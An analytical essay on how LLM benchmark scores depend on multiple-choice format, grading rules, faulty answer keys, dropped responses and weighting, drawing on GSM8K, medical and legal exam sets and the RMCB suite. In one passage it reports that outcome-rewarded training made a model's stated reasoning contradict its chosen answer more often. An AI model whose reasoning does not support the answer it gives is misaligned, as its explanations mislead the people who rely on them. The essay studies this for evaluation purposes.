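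Several teams have turned GSM8K's free-answer problems into multiple-choice questions, but they got the wrong options from different sources. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write four plausible wrong answers to each problem. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that listen to spoken questions, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write three. Raman and colleagues used a published version whose wrong options are mistakes that 60 open models had made.

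Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, instead used rules to create three wrong options for each of 300 GSM8K problems. One was 5% away from the right answer, one was 20% away, and one combined numbers from the question at random. For the baker who has 26 rolls left, this might give 27, 31 and 74. A model that failed to subtract the 70 rolls sold would get 96, and the absence of that option could prompt it to check its work. Options drawn from real mistakes would probably include 96.

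Song and colleagues added "something else" as a fifth option. In one version it was never correct, and the right number was equally likely to be any of the other four options. GPT-4o scored 92.0% with free answers and 91.3% with options. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, rose from 58.7% to 67.3% with options, while the smaller Llama 3.2 1B fell from 48.0% to 10.7%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Options don't always raise scores, and a very weak model may be unable to match its own result to a letter.

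The gain can be larger on harder problems. In *HARP* (2024), a set of challenging maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64.2% with short answers and about 80% with five options. Guessing at random on the 35.8% it couldn't solve would have added about 7 points, so guessing doesn't explain the other 9. The list of options rules out most wrong results, and a model can also work backwards by testing each option. In the baker's case, it could add 70 to each number and see which total makes 12 trays of 8.

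Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. All the models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. To separate this from luck, the researchers defined exploitation as

*E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub>(1 − 1/*k*),

where *A*<sub>MC</sub> is accuracy with options and *A*<sub>FT</sub> is accuracy with free text. This is the gain left after crediting the free-text score with random guesses on every question it got wrong. Exploitation was generally higher for reasoning models than for others. One innocent explanation is that a model solves the problem slightly wrongly and then picks the nearest option. Among reasoning models, this accounted for only about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without.

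Some of the gap may come from grading. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a fixed program, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. They also marked a numerical answer wrong if it included incorrect extra digits. Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems because the model only needs to give a letter.

### Taking options away from medical questions

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,576 questions from MedQA's US set, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a collection written for US board preparation. Each question was asked with and without its options, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the free answers. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. With four options, guessing at random on the missed questions would raise 50.9% to about 63%. By Raman and colleagues' formula, exploitation is the remaining gap to 82.3%,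 about 19 points.

*ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar fall for seven models on five diagnostic datasets, from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without. The fall varied widely between datasets. On one public set of skin cases, average accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 44.3%. On a private set of skin cases, GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 84.8%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 94.9% to 60.6%. A dataset can therefore separate models well without options even when their scores with options are close to 100%.

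Specialised medical models lost the most in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. In *ROUNDS*, two versions of the medical model Med42 lost 40 and 42 points on the public skin cases. These models may have had more practice with exam questions than with open diagnosis, but neither result shows this directly. A hospital that uses multiple-choice scores to choose between a specialised and a general model could still pick the wrong one for its purpose.

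Removing the options can change the question, so these falls don't measure exactly how much medicine a model lacks. "Which of the following is the best next step?" has one best answer on a list of four, but without the list a doctor might suggest a different step that is also reasonable. A judge comparing that step with the reference answer would probably mark it wrong. Raman and colleagues avoided the worst cases by removing questions that mentioned the options or ended in an unfinished sentence. That left 63% of one collection of multiple-choice sets and 59% of MMLU-Pro. The remaining questions are a fairer test of the format, but they are a different set from the original.

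### What the options give away

A model can score above chance from the answer options alone. When Raman and colleagues showed models only the options, Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. Using more and harder options only partly solves this problem. After correcting for chance, the researchers found that MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, was usually harder to exploit this way than MMLU, which has four. But reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's.

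Memory may explain part of this. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to write the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, which suggests that some of the questions were in their training data. Distinctive options can also let a model infer the question, however. The models' accuracy held up on questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memory does not seem to explain most of their multiple-choice scores.

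One way to stop models from answering by elimination is to replace the right answer with "none of the others is correct". Raman and colleagues did this in one question out of every *k*, and replaced a wrong option in the rest. When models reasoned before seeing the options, most scored 2 to 15 points lower with the altered list than with the ordinary one. DeepSeek-R1 (70B) recognised only 58% of the cases in which the right answer was missing. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also made this substitution, and where an exam question offered combinations of statements, it asked the model to list the correct statements itself. Doing the same with LEXam would be close to using its 32-option version without showing the options.

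### Order and negative wording

The position of the right answer matters if a model favours certain letters. On a four-option set, a model that always answers A gets 25% if the right answers are spread evenly, but 40% if A is right 40% of the time. Fan and colleagues therefore balanced the positions of LEXam's right answers. The study of medical classifiers mentioned earlier includes a baseline that ignores the question and always picks the option most often right in the training data. If a real model barely beats that baseline, its score is little evidence of medical knowledge.

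Balancing the answer key stops a model's preference for certain answer positions from helping on average, but it does not remove the preference. To see how much a model's choices depend on order, an evaluator can ask the same question several times with the options shuffled, as *HARP* did.

A "something else" option tests a related weakness, because a model has to reject every specific answer before choosing it. On three versions of Song and colleagues' questions with the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5 scored 83.7% when "something else" was never right, 69.7% when it was right a fifth of the time, and 16.7% when it was always right.

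Negative wording also lowers accuracy. LEXam includes questions that ask which statements are *incorrect*, and in the 16-option version every group of models did worse on them. Small models scored close to chance, and Fan and colleagues were surprised that the drop was especially large for reasoning models. A model may apply the law correctly but default to listing the true statements. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* reports accuracy on "except" and "not" questions separately, so the average doesn't hide such failures.

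### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The option a model picks doesn't show how it reached that answer. Song and colleagues had students read the models' working, and counted the reasoning as correct only if every step was right. On true/false versions of the GSM8K problems, Gemma 7B scored 98.3% when the right answer was "true" and 10.0% when it was "false", because it mostly answered "true". Its reasoning was fully correct on 57.0% of the first group and 45.7% of the second.

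The opposite mistake was also common. When "something else" was always the right option, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the problems but chose it on only 16.7%. Some models worked out the correct number, didn't find it among the options and kept recalculating until they reached a number that was listed.

Training on multiple-choice questions can widen the mismatch between a model's reasoning and the option it chooses. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on Chinese judicial exam questions using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option also rose, from 7% to 31%. In the paper's main experiment, the same kind of training brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 58.5% accuracy on the law questions, but only 45.0% of its answers were both correct and consistent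 with its reasoning. On MedQA the figures were 63.6% and 57.8%. GPT-4o's gaps were much smaller, at 0.4 points on law and 3.3 on MedQA, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness, because a model can argue coherently from a false medical fact. Lin and colleagues also pooled the options of different questions and asked which of the regrouped statements were correct. GPT-4o's share of correct and consistent answers on the medical questions fell from 83.0% to 40.4%. A model only has to recognise one right option in the original questions, but after regrouping it has to judge every statement, as in LEXam with 32 options.

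### Prompt wording

Prompt instructions can change a score even when the questions and answer format stay the same. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. The baseline, the standard prompt from Stanford's widely used HELM evaluation framework, did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 60.5% with that prompt, 61.4% with the same instruction in a different layout, and 66.2% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. Two methods that searched automatically for better examples or instructions added almost nothing more.

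Asking the model to reason therefore had the largest effect, and the exact wording mattered much less. The gain also depended on the model. Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points on average from its best prompt, while o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained 2.3.

Better prompts can change a ranking because they help some models more than others. The order changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt. On GSM8K with the standard prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1%. With the best prompt for each, GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2%. Picking the best of five prompts on the test questions slightly favours lucky results, but GPT-4o's gain of nearly 10 points is too large to be luck alone.

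The effect of a prompt can also depend on the answer format. Song and colleagues noticed that models tended to choose "true" or "false" before solving the problem, so they added a version of the prompt that told the models to solve it first. RMCB's six models are all reasoning models, which probably makes them less sensitive to missing instructions. Still, RMCB's LEXam prompt is long and its GSM8K prompt is bare, so the law and arithmetic sets differ in prompt as well as subject.

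### Why researchers still use multiple choice

Multiple choice is cheap to grade, and two evaluators who extract the same letter will agree on the score. Free answers in medicine or law usually need a human or model grader, which costs more and can make mistakes. Multiple choice also allows comparison with people who sat the same exam. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept MedQA's original format, so they could compare every model's accuracy with the human pass mark of 60%, though all 14 models passed. Some questions, such as choosing the best of several explanations in ReClor, make little sense without their options.

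People rarely give a language model a list of answers to choose from. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice score is better evidence for tasks where someone has already narrowed the possibilities, such as checking a doctor's short list of diagnoses, than for producing a diagnosis without such a list.

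A compromise is to have the model reason first and show it the options only afterwards. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy was then a good proxy for free-text accuracy, and grading stays simple. However, a reasoning model will start reasoning again when it sees the options. The researchers prevented this in the Qwen3 models by switching off the reasoning mode for the second step, but not every model has such a switch.

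## Grading: different rules for maths, medicine and law

In every format, a person or a program must judge whether each response is right. Mathematicians, doctors and lawyers have different customs for judging answers. A suite that covers all three fields can follow these customs or override them, and the choice affects its accuracy scores.

### Three ways to grade

String matching is the simplest method. It takes very little compute and always gives the same text the same grade. Most of its mistakes come from extracting the answer. A program that takes the first letter in "not B, as one might think, but C" will record B, and one that doesn't treat 1,200 and 1200 as the same number will reject a correct answer. The method works less well when the answer is an expression. RMCB's MATH key consists of the final results of worked solutions to competition problems, and (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1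 are equal but don't match as strings.

A model grader can recognise such equivalents. RMCB's instructions describe the grader as a teacher's assistant who marks the final answer right or wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues stress that the grader only compares two answers and doesn't need to know the right one itself. As evidence, they cite earlier research in which GPT-4's judgements differed from people's by 4.5% on average. But they used GPT-5-nano, and they report no check of its verdicts against human ones. An error rate of a few per cent would matter on GSM8K, where several models score within a point of each other, although comparing two plain numbers is probably easier than the average grading task.

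The third method is partial credit. A person or a model compares the response with a reference answer and awards marks on a scale. This is the most expensive method, and competent human graders often disagree. The mean mark is also different from accuracy, because a set of answers can average 40 out of 100 even if none is fully right.

### What counts as right in each field

School maths is the easiest to grade, because a GSM8K problem has one correct number and the working earns no marks. Financial questions are harder. In RMCB's sample of TAT-QA, which asks about company reports, 41% of the answers are the result of a calculation, 44% are a phrase from the report and 12% are several phrases. A calculated margin might appear in the answer key as 0.1234 and in a response as 12.3%. The instructions to RMCB's grader contain no rule about rounding or units, so the grader has to judge whether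 these match.

That may be one reason for the low scores on FinQA, the financial set in RMCB's test pool. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B scored 34% to 37% on it, compared with 84% to 94% on MATH's competition problems. The financial questions also require a model to find the right figures in a long text, which may be the harder part.

Medical exams conventionally ask for the single best option. The other three treatments in a board-exam question may also be useful, but choosing one of them earns nothing. Because the response comes down to one letter, different teams should be able to reproduce each other's scores. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training medical models, reports 76.8% on MedQA for Qwen3-8B before that training, and RMCB reports 77.7% for the same model.

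The exception is the 59% that Zeng and colleagues report. The cause is more likely to be specific to Qwen3-8B, such as the mode it ran in or how its responses ended, than the model that judged the answers being too strict. Both teams also tested Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA and got similar scores, 60.0% for Zeng and colleagues and 61.6% for Mu and colleagues. If the judge were too strict, it would have lowered Zeng and colleagues' scores for both models.

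Lawyers expect an argument grounded in a particular legal system. For LEXam's open questions, Fan and colleagues instruct the model to assume that Swiss law applies unless the question or course indicates otherwise, and to cite the exact paragraph, number or letter of an article rather than the whole article. RMCB's version of this prompt replaces Swiss law with "the applicable jurisdiction" and takes its example from a "Contracts Act" instead of the Swiss code. The Swiss wording would give a model more help in determining which country's law to use.

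Legal answers can also depend on a date. In LegalBench, RMCB's legal test set, 44% of the items are questions about citizenship law in different countries, and models must answer according to the law as of 1 January 2020. The answers are yes or no, so grading is easy, but a model whose answer correctly reflected a later reform would be marked wrong.

### Two gradings of LEXam

Both Fan and colleagues and Khanmohammadi and colleagues report results on LEXam, and their methods for the open questions have little in common.

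Two of the LEXam researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote a grading prompt and revised it during a pilot study until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's marks. The prompt rewards answers that follow the structure of the professor's model answer and penalises errors typical of the field, such as invented or incorrect citations. GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 then mark each answer separately, and the final mark is the lowest of the three.

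The lowest mark is taken because language models may favour answers written by themselves or by related models. If Qwen3-32B marks another Qwen model too generously, one of the other two graders can bring the mark down. Graders also differ in general strictness. In a comparison of four models, Fan and colleagues found GPT-4o the most generous and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stricter, with DeepSeek-R1 in between. The rule corrects only for generous marking, so if a grader were unfairly harsh on a competitor's answers, the unfairness would remain.

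Taking the minimum also lowers marks overall. Suppose that three graders are equally strict on average and that their marks vary independently around the same value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the lowest mark is then about 0.85σ below that value. If σ were 10 points out of 100, the final marks would be about 8 points lower than any one grader's average. This matters little when the same graders mark every model, but it means that the absolute level of a LEXam mark depends partly on the number of graders.

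#### Checking the graders against three lawyers

Fan and colleagues had three legal experts mark 50 randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs on a scale of 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had finished or were working on a doctorate. They worked independently after short instructions, and their marks show how much agreement to expect between human graders.

The average correlation between two lawyers' marks was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the marks rise and fall together perfectly. Correlation ignores differences in strictness. If one lawyer always gave two marks fewer than another, their correlation would still be 1. The weighted kappa does take strictness into account. It is defined as

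κ = 1 − (Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *O<sub>ij</sub>*) / (Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *E<sub>ij</sub>*),

where *O<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of answers to which one lawyer gave *i* marks and the other gave *j*. *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the share one would expect if each lawyer kept the same overall distribution of marks but the two sets were paired at random. The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is proportional to (*i* − *j*)², so a disagreement of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one.

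The lawyers' average kappa was 0.49, so their squared disagreements were about half as large as random pairing would produce. Agreement at that level is more often called moderate, though Fan and colleagues call it substantial. Two lawyers' marks for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. If the pass mark were 5, they would often disagree about whether a middling answer had passed.

To test whether the three-model panel could stand in for a lawyer, the researchers left out one lawyer at a time and compared both that lawyer's score and the panel's score with the mean of the other two lawyers' scores. For example, if the lawyers gave an answer 4, 7 and 8 and the panel gave it 6, leaving out the first lawyer makes the mean 7.5, and the panel's 6 is closer to it than the lawyer's 4. Over the 50 answers, the panel was closer than the left-out lawyer on 36, 34 and 37 answers, depending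 on which lawyer was left out. All three results were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

This is good evidence that the panel's marks are about as close to a typical lawyer's as another lawyer's would be, but weaker evidence that the marks are right. A grader that avoids extreme marks has an advantage in this comparison, because the mean of two people's marks is rarely extreme. The model and human marks also differed most on the answers that the lawyers disagreed about. Fifty answers are few for a set that covers more than a hundred courses, and because the prompt favours the professor's model answer, a sound argument for the other side of a disputed point could lose marks.

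#### Why the two results do not compare

In the LEXam paper, Qwen3-32B has an average mark of 40.0 on the open questions. In RMCB, the smaller Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 46% on LEXam. An average mark and an accuracy are different measures, so these figures do not show that the smaller model is better at legal questions.

An average mark and a percentage of correct answers are different units. A model that earned 40 marks out of 100 on every answer would average 40, but it would score 0% under a strict right-or-wrong rule. A model that wrote perfect answers to 40% of the questions and worthless answers to the rest would get 40 under both rules. The average mark alone doesn't show which of the two a model resembles.

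RMCB's grader has to decide whether a response's conclusion matches the key, which is also awkward for open questions because the key is the professor's full answer. One question asks whether a Swiss arbitration law governs a contract between A, B and C, and the correct conclusion is that it does not. A response that reached this conclusion for a bad reason could earn full credit from RMCB's grader, but a LEXam grader should take marks off. A response that identified the right issue and rule but miscounted the relevant parties would get 0 in RMCB and a fair number of marks in LEXam.

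There is some reason to doubt a small model as a grader. When Fan and colleagues tested possible graders one at a time, only the strong commercial models and very large reasoning models consistently did better than the lawyers. GPT-5-nano, RMCB's grader, averaged 27 marks when it answered LEXam's open questions itself, the lowest of the 17 reasoning models in the comparison. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than writing one, so the low score doesn't prove that it grades badly.

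The questions differ too. RMCB's LEXam sample mixes open and multiple-choice questions, and 582 of the 1,000 come from a course on Swiss law. Only one open question in LEXam's test set comes from that course, so well over half of RMCB's sample must be multiple choice. RMCB's 46% is therefore mostly a multiple-choice score, and it covers only English questions and the responses left after exclusions.

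### Dropped responses

The exclusions affected some models much more than others. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say they valued sound reasoning traces above equal numbers per model. That makes sense for training confidence estimators, since an empty response contains no reasoning to learn from, but it distorts comparisons between models.

The table gives five models' results on RMCB's 1,000 LEXam items, first without the unusable responses and then with them counted as wrong.

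| Model | Responses kept | Correct | Accuracy on kept responses | Accuracy on all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 639 | 295 | 46.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 687 | 313 | 45.6% | 31.3% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 946 | 246 | 26.0% | 24.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 562 | 144 | 25.6% | 14.4% |
| Magistral Small | 928 | 212 | 22.8% | 21.2% |

On the responses kept, Phi-4-mini is level with EXAONE, a model eight times its size. On all items, it is 10 points behind EXAONE and drops below Magistral. The two Qwen models also change places, though by small margins.

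School maths has the same problem. Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-14B both score 97% on GSM8K, but Phi-4-mini's score is based on only 849 responses, of which 824 were correct. Over all 1,000 items, Phi-4-mini scores 82% and Qwen3-14B scores 95%.

Neither convention shows what the models would have scored if every response had been usable. For Phi-4-mini on LEXam, the score would have been between 14%, if all 438 missing responses were wrong, and 58%, if all were right. It would probably have been in the lower part of that range, since a model is more likely to get stuck on questions that are hard for it. For the same reason, the accuracy on kept responses is probably too high. It leaves out some of the hardest questions for each model, and those questions differ between models.

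An evaluator could avoid the problem by reporting the number of unusable responses beside the accuracy, or by comparing models only on items they all completed. RMCB's appendix gives the numbers of responses kept, so readers can at least work out how many were unusable.

### Magistral's 14% on school maths

Magistral Small, which has 23.6 billion parameters, has the strangest result in RMCB. It got 14% of GSM8K problems right (126 of 909) and 72% of MedQA questions (694 of 970). Phi-4-mini, with a sixth as many parameters, got 97% on GSM8K and 32% on MedQA.

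Magistral failed six in seven school-level maths problems, which is rare for a reasoning model of its size, and four of the other models in RMCB scored between 94% and 97%. The gap between its medical and maths scores may therefore not mean that it is good at medicine but can't do arithmetic. Its other results help to narrow down the cause.

| Question set | Form of answer | Magistral Small | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-14B |
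|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 14% | 97% | 97% |
| MATH | Number or expression | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| FinQA | Mostly numbers | 3% | 26% | 36% |
| MMLU-Pro | Letter | 33% | 54% | 78% |
| MedQA | Letter | 72% | 32% | 83% |
| ARC | Letter | 87% | 81% | 95% |
| QuaRTz | Letter | 88% | 79% | 93% |

Magistral does badly wherever it has to produce numbers, and the trouble seems to arise while it is working out the answer, not in the grading. The grader of free answers could have misread the way Magistral writes its results, but Magistral is also 21 points behind Phi-4-mini on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set that RMCB grades by comparing letters. About 40% of MMLU-Pro is maths, physics, chemistry and engineering, where many questions require a calculation.

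The grader found no result in 63% of the intermediate stages of Magistral's responses on GSM8K and 73% on MATH, compared with 32% and 40% for Qwen3-14B. Much of Magistral's text on these problems seems to have wandered without reaching a number.

One setting could have this effect. To prevent endless repetition, Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave Magistral a frequency penalty of 1.5, following, they write, the recommendations in the model's original release. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature zero it picks the highest. A frequency penalty α lowers the score of each token in proportion to how often the response has already used it:

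new score = old score − α × (number of earlier uses).

A model can often rephrase a sentence to avoid a heavily penalised word, but it has no substitute for a digit in arithmetic. If the model has written the digit 2 eight times, a penalty of α = 1.5 per use lowers that digit's score by 12 points. The model will then write 2 again only if, before the penalty, the odds in favour of 2 over every unused alternative were more than about 160,000 to 1. In the baker problem, where the answer is 26, a model that goes over the sum a few times will write the digit 2 more than eight times. It may eventually write a wrong digit just because that digit hasn't been used yet. The damage should be smaller in medical questions, where the reasoning is mostly words and the final answer is a letter.

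This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues give no cause for the result. Phi-4-mini's score is evidence against it. That model also ran with penalties: a frequency penalty of 0.8 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which is a single deduction for any token already used. Eight uses of a digit would bring a deduction of 7.9 points instead of 12, and the model still got 97% on GSM8K. The larger penalty may cross some threshold, the two models may split numbers into tokens differently, or the cause may be something else, such as the GSM8K prompt, which contains no instructions.

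It would be easy to test this by running Magistral on the same 1,000 problems with the penalty set to zero and nothing else changed. Until someone does, the 14% is better treated as a fault in the measurement than as a finding about the model, and any average that includes it has the same fault.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader will mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it missed 24 of the 956 problems it answered. If RMCB's sample has the 1.7% rate of faulty problems that GSM8K's builders estimated, about 16 of the 956 are faulty, and these could account for up to two-thirds of the model's apparent mistakes. At this level of accuracy, a one-point gap between two models is hard to interpret.

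With yes/no questions, a wrong key can hurt or help. Suppose that a share *e* of the keys is wrong and that the errors have nothing to do with how hard the questions are. A model whose true accuracy is *a* then has a measured accuracy of

*A* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*,

because every wrong answer to a question with a wrong key counts as correct. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, with about 92% of its labels right, *e* would be 0.08. A perfect model would score 92%. Qwen3-8B's 81% in RMCB would correspond to a true accuracy of (0.812 − 0.08)/0.84, or 87%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the 92% dates from before the final cleaning.

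Errors in a question set's answer key also make models look more alike on that set than they are, whatever the subject. Under the same formula, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to a measured gap of 8.4.

In law, it is less clear when an answer key is wrong. The reference answer to the arbitration question takes one side of a disputed point. A grader who treats it as the only right answer will penalise a student who defends the other side well, though a professor might not.

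### Is there a real key for MedMCQA?

RMCB's medical test set has a more basic problem. It uses the test portion of MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and all six models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 82.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.7% | 27.7% |
| Magistral Small | 71.5% | 23.2% |
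| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 31.9% | 23.3% |

The sixth model, QwQ-32B, scored 28.1% on MedMCQA. Magistral is 40 points better than Phi-4-mini on one set of medical exam questions and no better on the other. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call MedMCQA exceptionally challenging because nearly all of their confidence estimators also failed on it. But the estimators would have failed in the same way if the labels "right" and "wrong" carried no information, because they would have had nothing to predict.

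Difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested averaged 82% on a mixture of exam questions that included MedMCQA. Some of those models are much stronger than RMCB's, but a set on which Qwen3-14B barely beats random guessing among four options would have pulled that average down.

The scores rule out some kinds of faulty answer key. If the key were off by one letter, a competent model would score far below 25%, because nearly all its right answers would be marked wrong. If the key consisted of random letters, every model would score 25%, give or take about 1 point for a set of this size, and Qwen3-14B's 29% is too high for that. A key with the same letter for every question fits better. A model's accuracy would then be the share of questions on which it picked that letter, which could easily be 23% for one model and 29% for another.

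Such a key can arise by accident. Publishers of question sets sometimes withhold the test answers to prevent training on them, and put a placeholder such as −1 in the answer field. In Python, which most evaluation scripts use, position −1 in a list means the last item, so a script that used the placeholder to look up a letter in the list A, B, C, D would return D without an error.

It is a conjecture that this happened in RMCB. Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that they derived each letter from the dataset's field for the correct option, but they don't discuss whether that field holds real answers in the test portion. Inspecting the 6,150 MedMCQA records, which make up 12% of RMCB's test pool, would settle the question. Until someone does, the MedMCQA figures can't be used as evidence about any model's medical knowledge.

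## Weighting: pooled scores, averages and equal samples

Even with perfect grading, testing a model on ten question sets produces ten accuracies. Combining them into one score requires deciding how much each set counts. Papers seldom discuss this decision, because choosing a familiar kind of average already sets the weights.

### Three averages and their weights

Suppose a suite has *K* question sets and *N* items in all. Set *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* items, of which a model gets *c<sub>i</sub>* right, so the model's accuracy on that set is *a<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*.

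Pooled accuracy is the number of correct items divided by the number of items:

*A*<sub>pool</sub> = Σ *c<sub>i</sub>* / *N* = Σ (*n<sub>i</sub>*/*N*) *a<sub>i</sub>*.

Set-averaged accuracy is the plain mean of the accuracies:

*A*<sub>set</sub> = (1/*K*) Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*.

Domain-averaged accuracy takes the mean within each domain first and then the mean of those results. With *D* domains, and *K<sub>d</sub>* sets in domain *d*,

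*A*<sub>dom</sub> = (1/*D*) Σ<sub>d</sub> [(1/*K<sub>d</sub>*) Σ<sub>i in d</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*].

All three have the form Σ *w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>*, with weights that add up to 1. Each set's weight is *n<sub>i</sub>*/*N* in the pooled score, 1/*K* in the set average and 1/(*D* × *K<sub>d</sub>*) in the domain average. Machine-learning papers often call the pooled score a micro-average and the other two macro-averages, but usage varies, so readers have to check what the authors averaged.

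If every set has the same number of items *n*, then *N* = *Kn* and the pooled weight *n<sub>i</sub>*/*N* becomes 1/*K*. Pooled and set-averaged accuracy are then identical. Khanmohammadi and colleagues made the sets equal in RMCB's training pool by drawing 1,000 items from each.

| Sets in RMCB's training pool | Weight if pooled or set-averaged | Weight if domain-averaged |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, TAT-QA, MedQA, LEXam | 10% each | 20% each |
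| ARC, CommonsenseQA 2.0, LogiQA, OpenBookQA, QuaRTz, ReClor | 10% each | 3.3% each |
| The six general sets together | 60% | 20% |

Equal-size sampling stops a set from dominating the pool just because it has more questions, but the suite still gives more weight to domains with more sets. Six of RMCB's ten sets are labelled "general reasoning", so general questions make up 60% of the pool and law 10%. Adding a second law set of the same size would raise law's share to 18%, even if the team considered law no more important than before.

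Similar sets raise the same problem. ARC and OpenBookQA both ask school science questions, and LogiQA and ReClor both draw on aptitude tests, so each pair arguably gives one kind of question double weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes weights that split influence among similar tasks, so that adding a near-copy changes little. It also points out that tasks, unlike voters in an election, have no claim to equal treatment.

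Taking equal samples also does not change the mix of questions within each dataset. The Swiss law course that supplies more than half of RMCB's LEXam sample accounts for almost 6% of the whole pool.

### LegalBench in the test pool

RMCB's test pool is unbalanced. LegalBench supplies 21,167 of its 51,951 items (40.7%), while FinQA supplies 2.2%. LegalBench's task on citizenship law alone has 9,306 items, which is 18% of the pool and more than the mathematics and finance sets combined.

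The imbalance came from a sampling procedure that was meant to be fair. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted LegalBench's 162 tasks into six types of legal reasoning and drew a quarter of the tasks from each, up to five per type, for a total of 15. They kept every test item in those tasks, so the citizenship task has 186 times as many items as the smallest task, which has 50 items on whether a court has power over a defendant.

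The effect is easy to see in a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Phi-4-mini.

| Test set | Share of items | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.6% | 91.6% | 94.0% | 2 |
| FinQA | 2.2% | 26.1% | 36.8% | 11 |
| MedMCQA | 11.8% | 23.3% | 27.7% | 4 |
| LegalBench | 40.7% | 47.2% | 67.6% | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23.1% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 23 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 12.5% | 73.8% | 81.9% | 8 |

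Qwen3-8B gets 32,726 of its 48,065 completed responses right (68.1%) and Phi-4-mini 23,593 of 44,409 (53.1%), a pooled lead of 15.0 points. Averaging the scores across sets gives 64.1% and 52.7%, a lead of 11.4 points. Averaging by domain, with MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard sharing one domain's weight, reduces the lead to 10.6 points.

The pooled lead is larger because the two sets with the widest gaps, LegalBench and MMLU-Pro, make up 64% of the items but get only a third of the weight in the set average. The LegalBench evidence is also rather odd, because nearly all its items here are yes/no questions and Phi-4-mini's 47% is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

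Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated their own main results, on confidence estimators, as an unweighted mean over the six test sets and then over the six models. LegalBench therefore counts for one sixth of the average. But the LegalBench score is itself pooled over items, 44% of which come from the citizenship task and another 21% from a task on housing problems.

### Phi-4-mini against Magistral Small, four ways

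Qwen3-8B scores higher than Phi-4-mini under every weighting, but the order of Phi-4-mini and Magistral Small is much less certain. These are their results on RMCB's training pool, given as correct answers out of usable responses.

| Question set | Phi-4-mini | Magistral Small | Phi-4-mini's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 824/849 (97.1%) | 126/909 (13.9%) | +83 |
| TAT-QA | 371/747 (49.7%) | 204/921 (22.1%) | +28 |
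| MedQA | 252/791 (31.9%) | 694/970 (71.5%) | −40 |
| LEXam | 144/562 (25.6%) | 212/928 (22.8%) | +3 |
| ARC | 661/811 (81.5%) | 855/986 (86.7%) | −5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 569/814 (69.9%) | 677/985 (68.7%) | +1 |
| LogiQA | 338/760 (44.5%) | 510/965 (52.8%) | −8 |
| OpenBookQA | 565/790 (71.5%) | 835/985 (84.8%) | −13 |
| QuaRTz | 644/815 (79.0%) | 877/992 (88.4%) | −9 |
| ReClor | 452/800 (56.5%) | 749/975 (76.8%) | −20 |
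| Total | 4,820/7,739 | 5,739/9,616 | |

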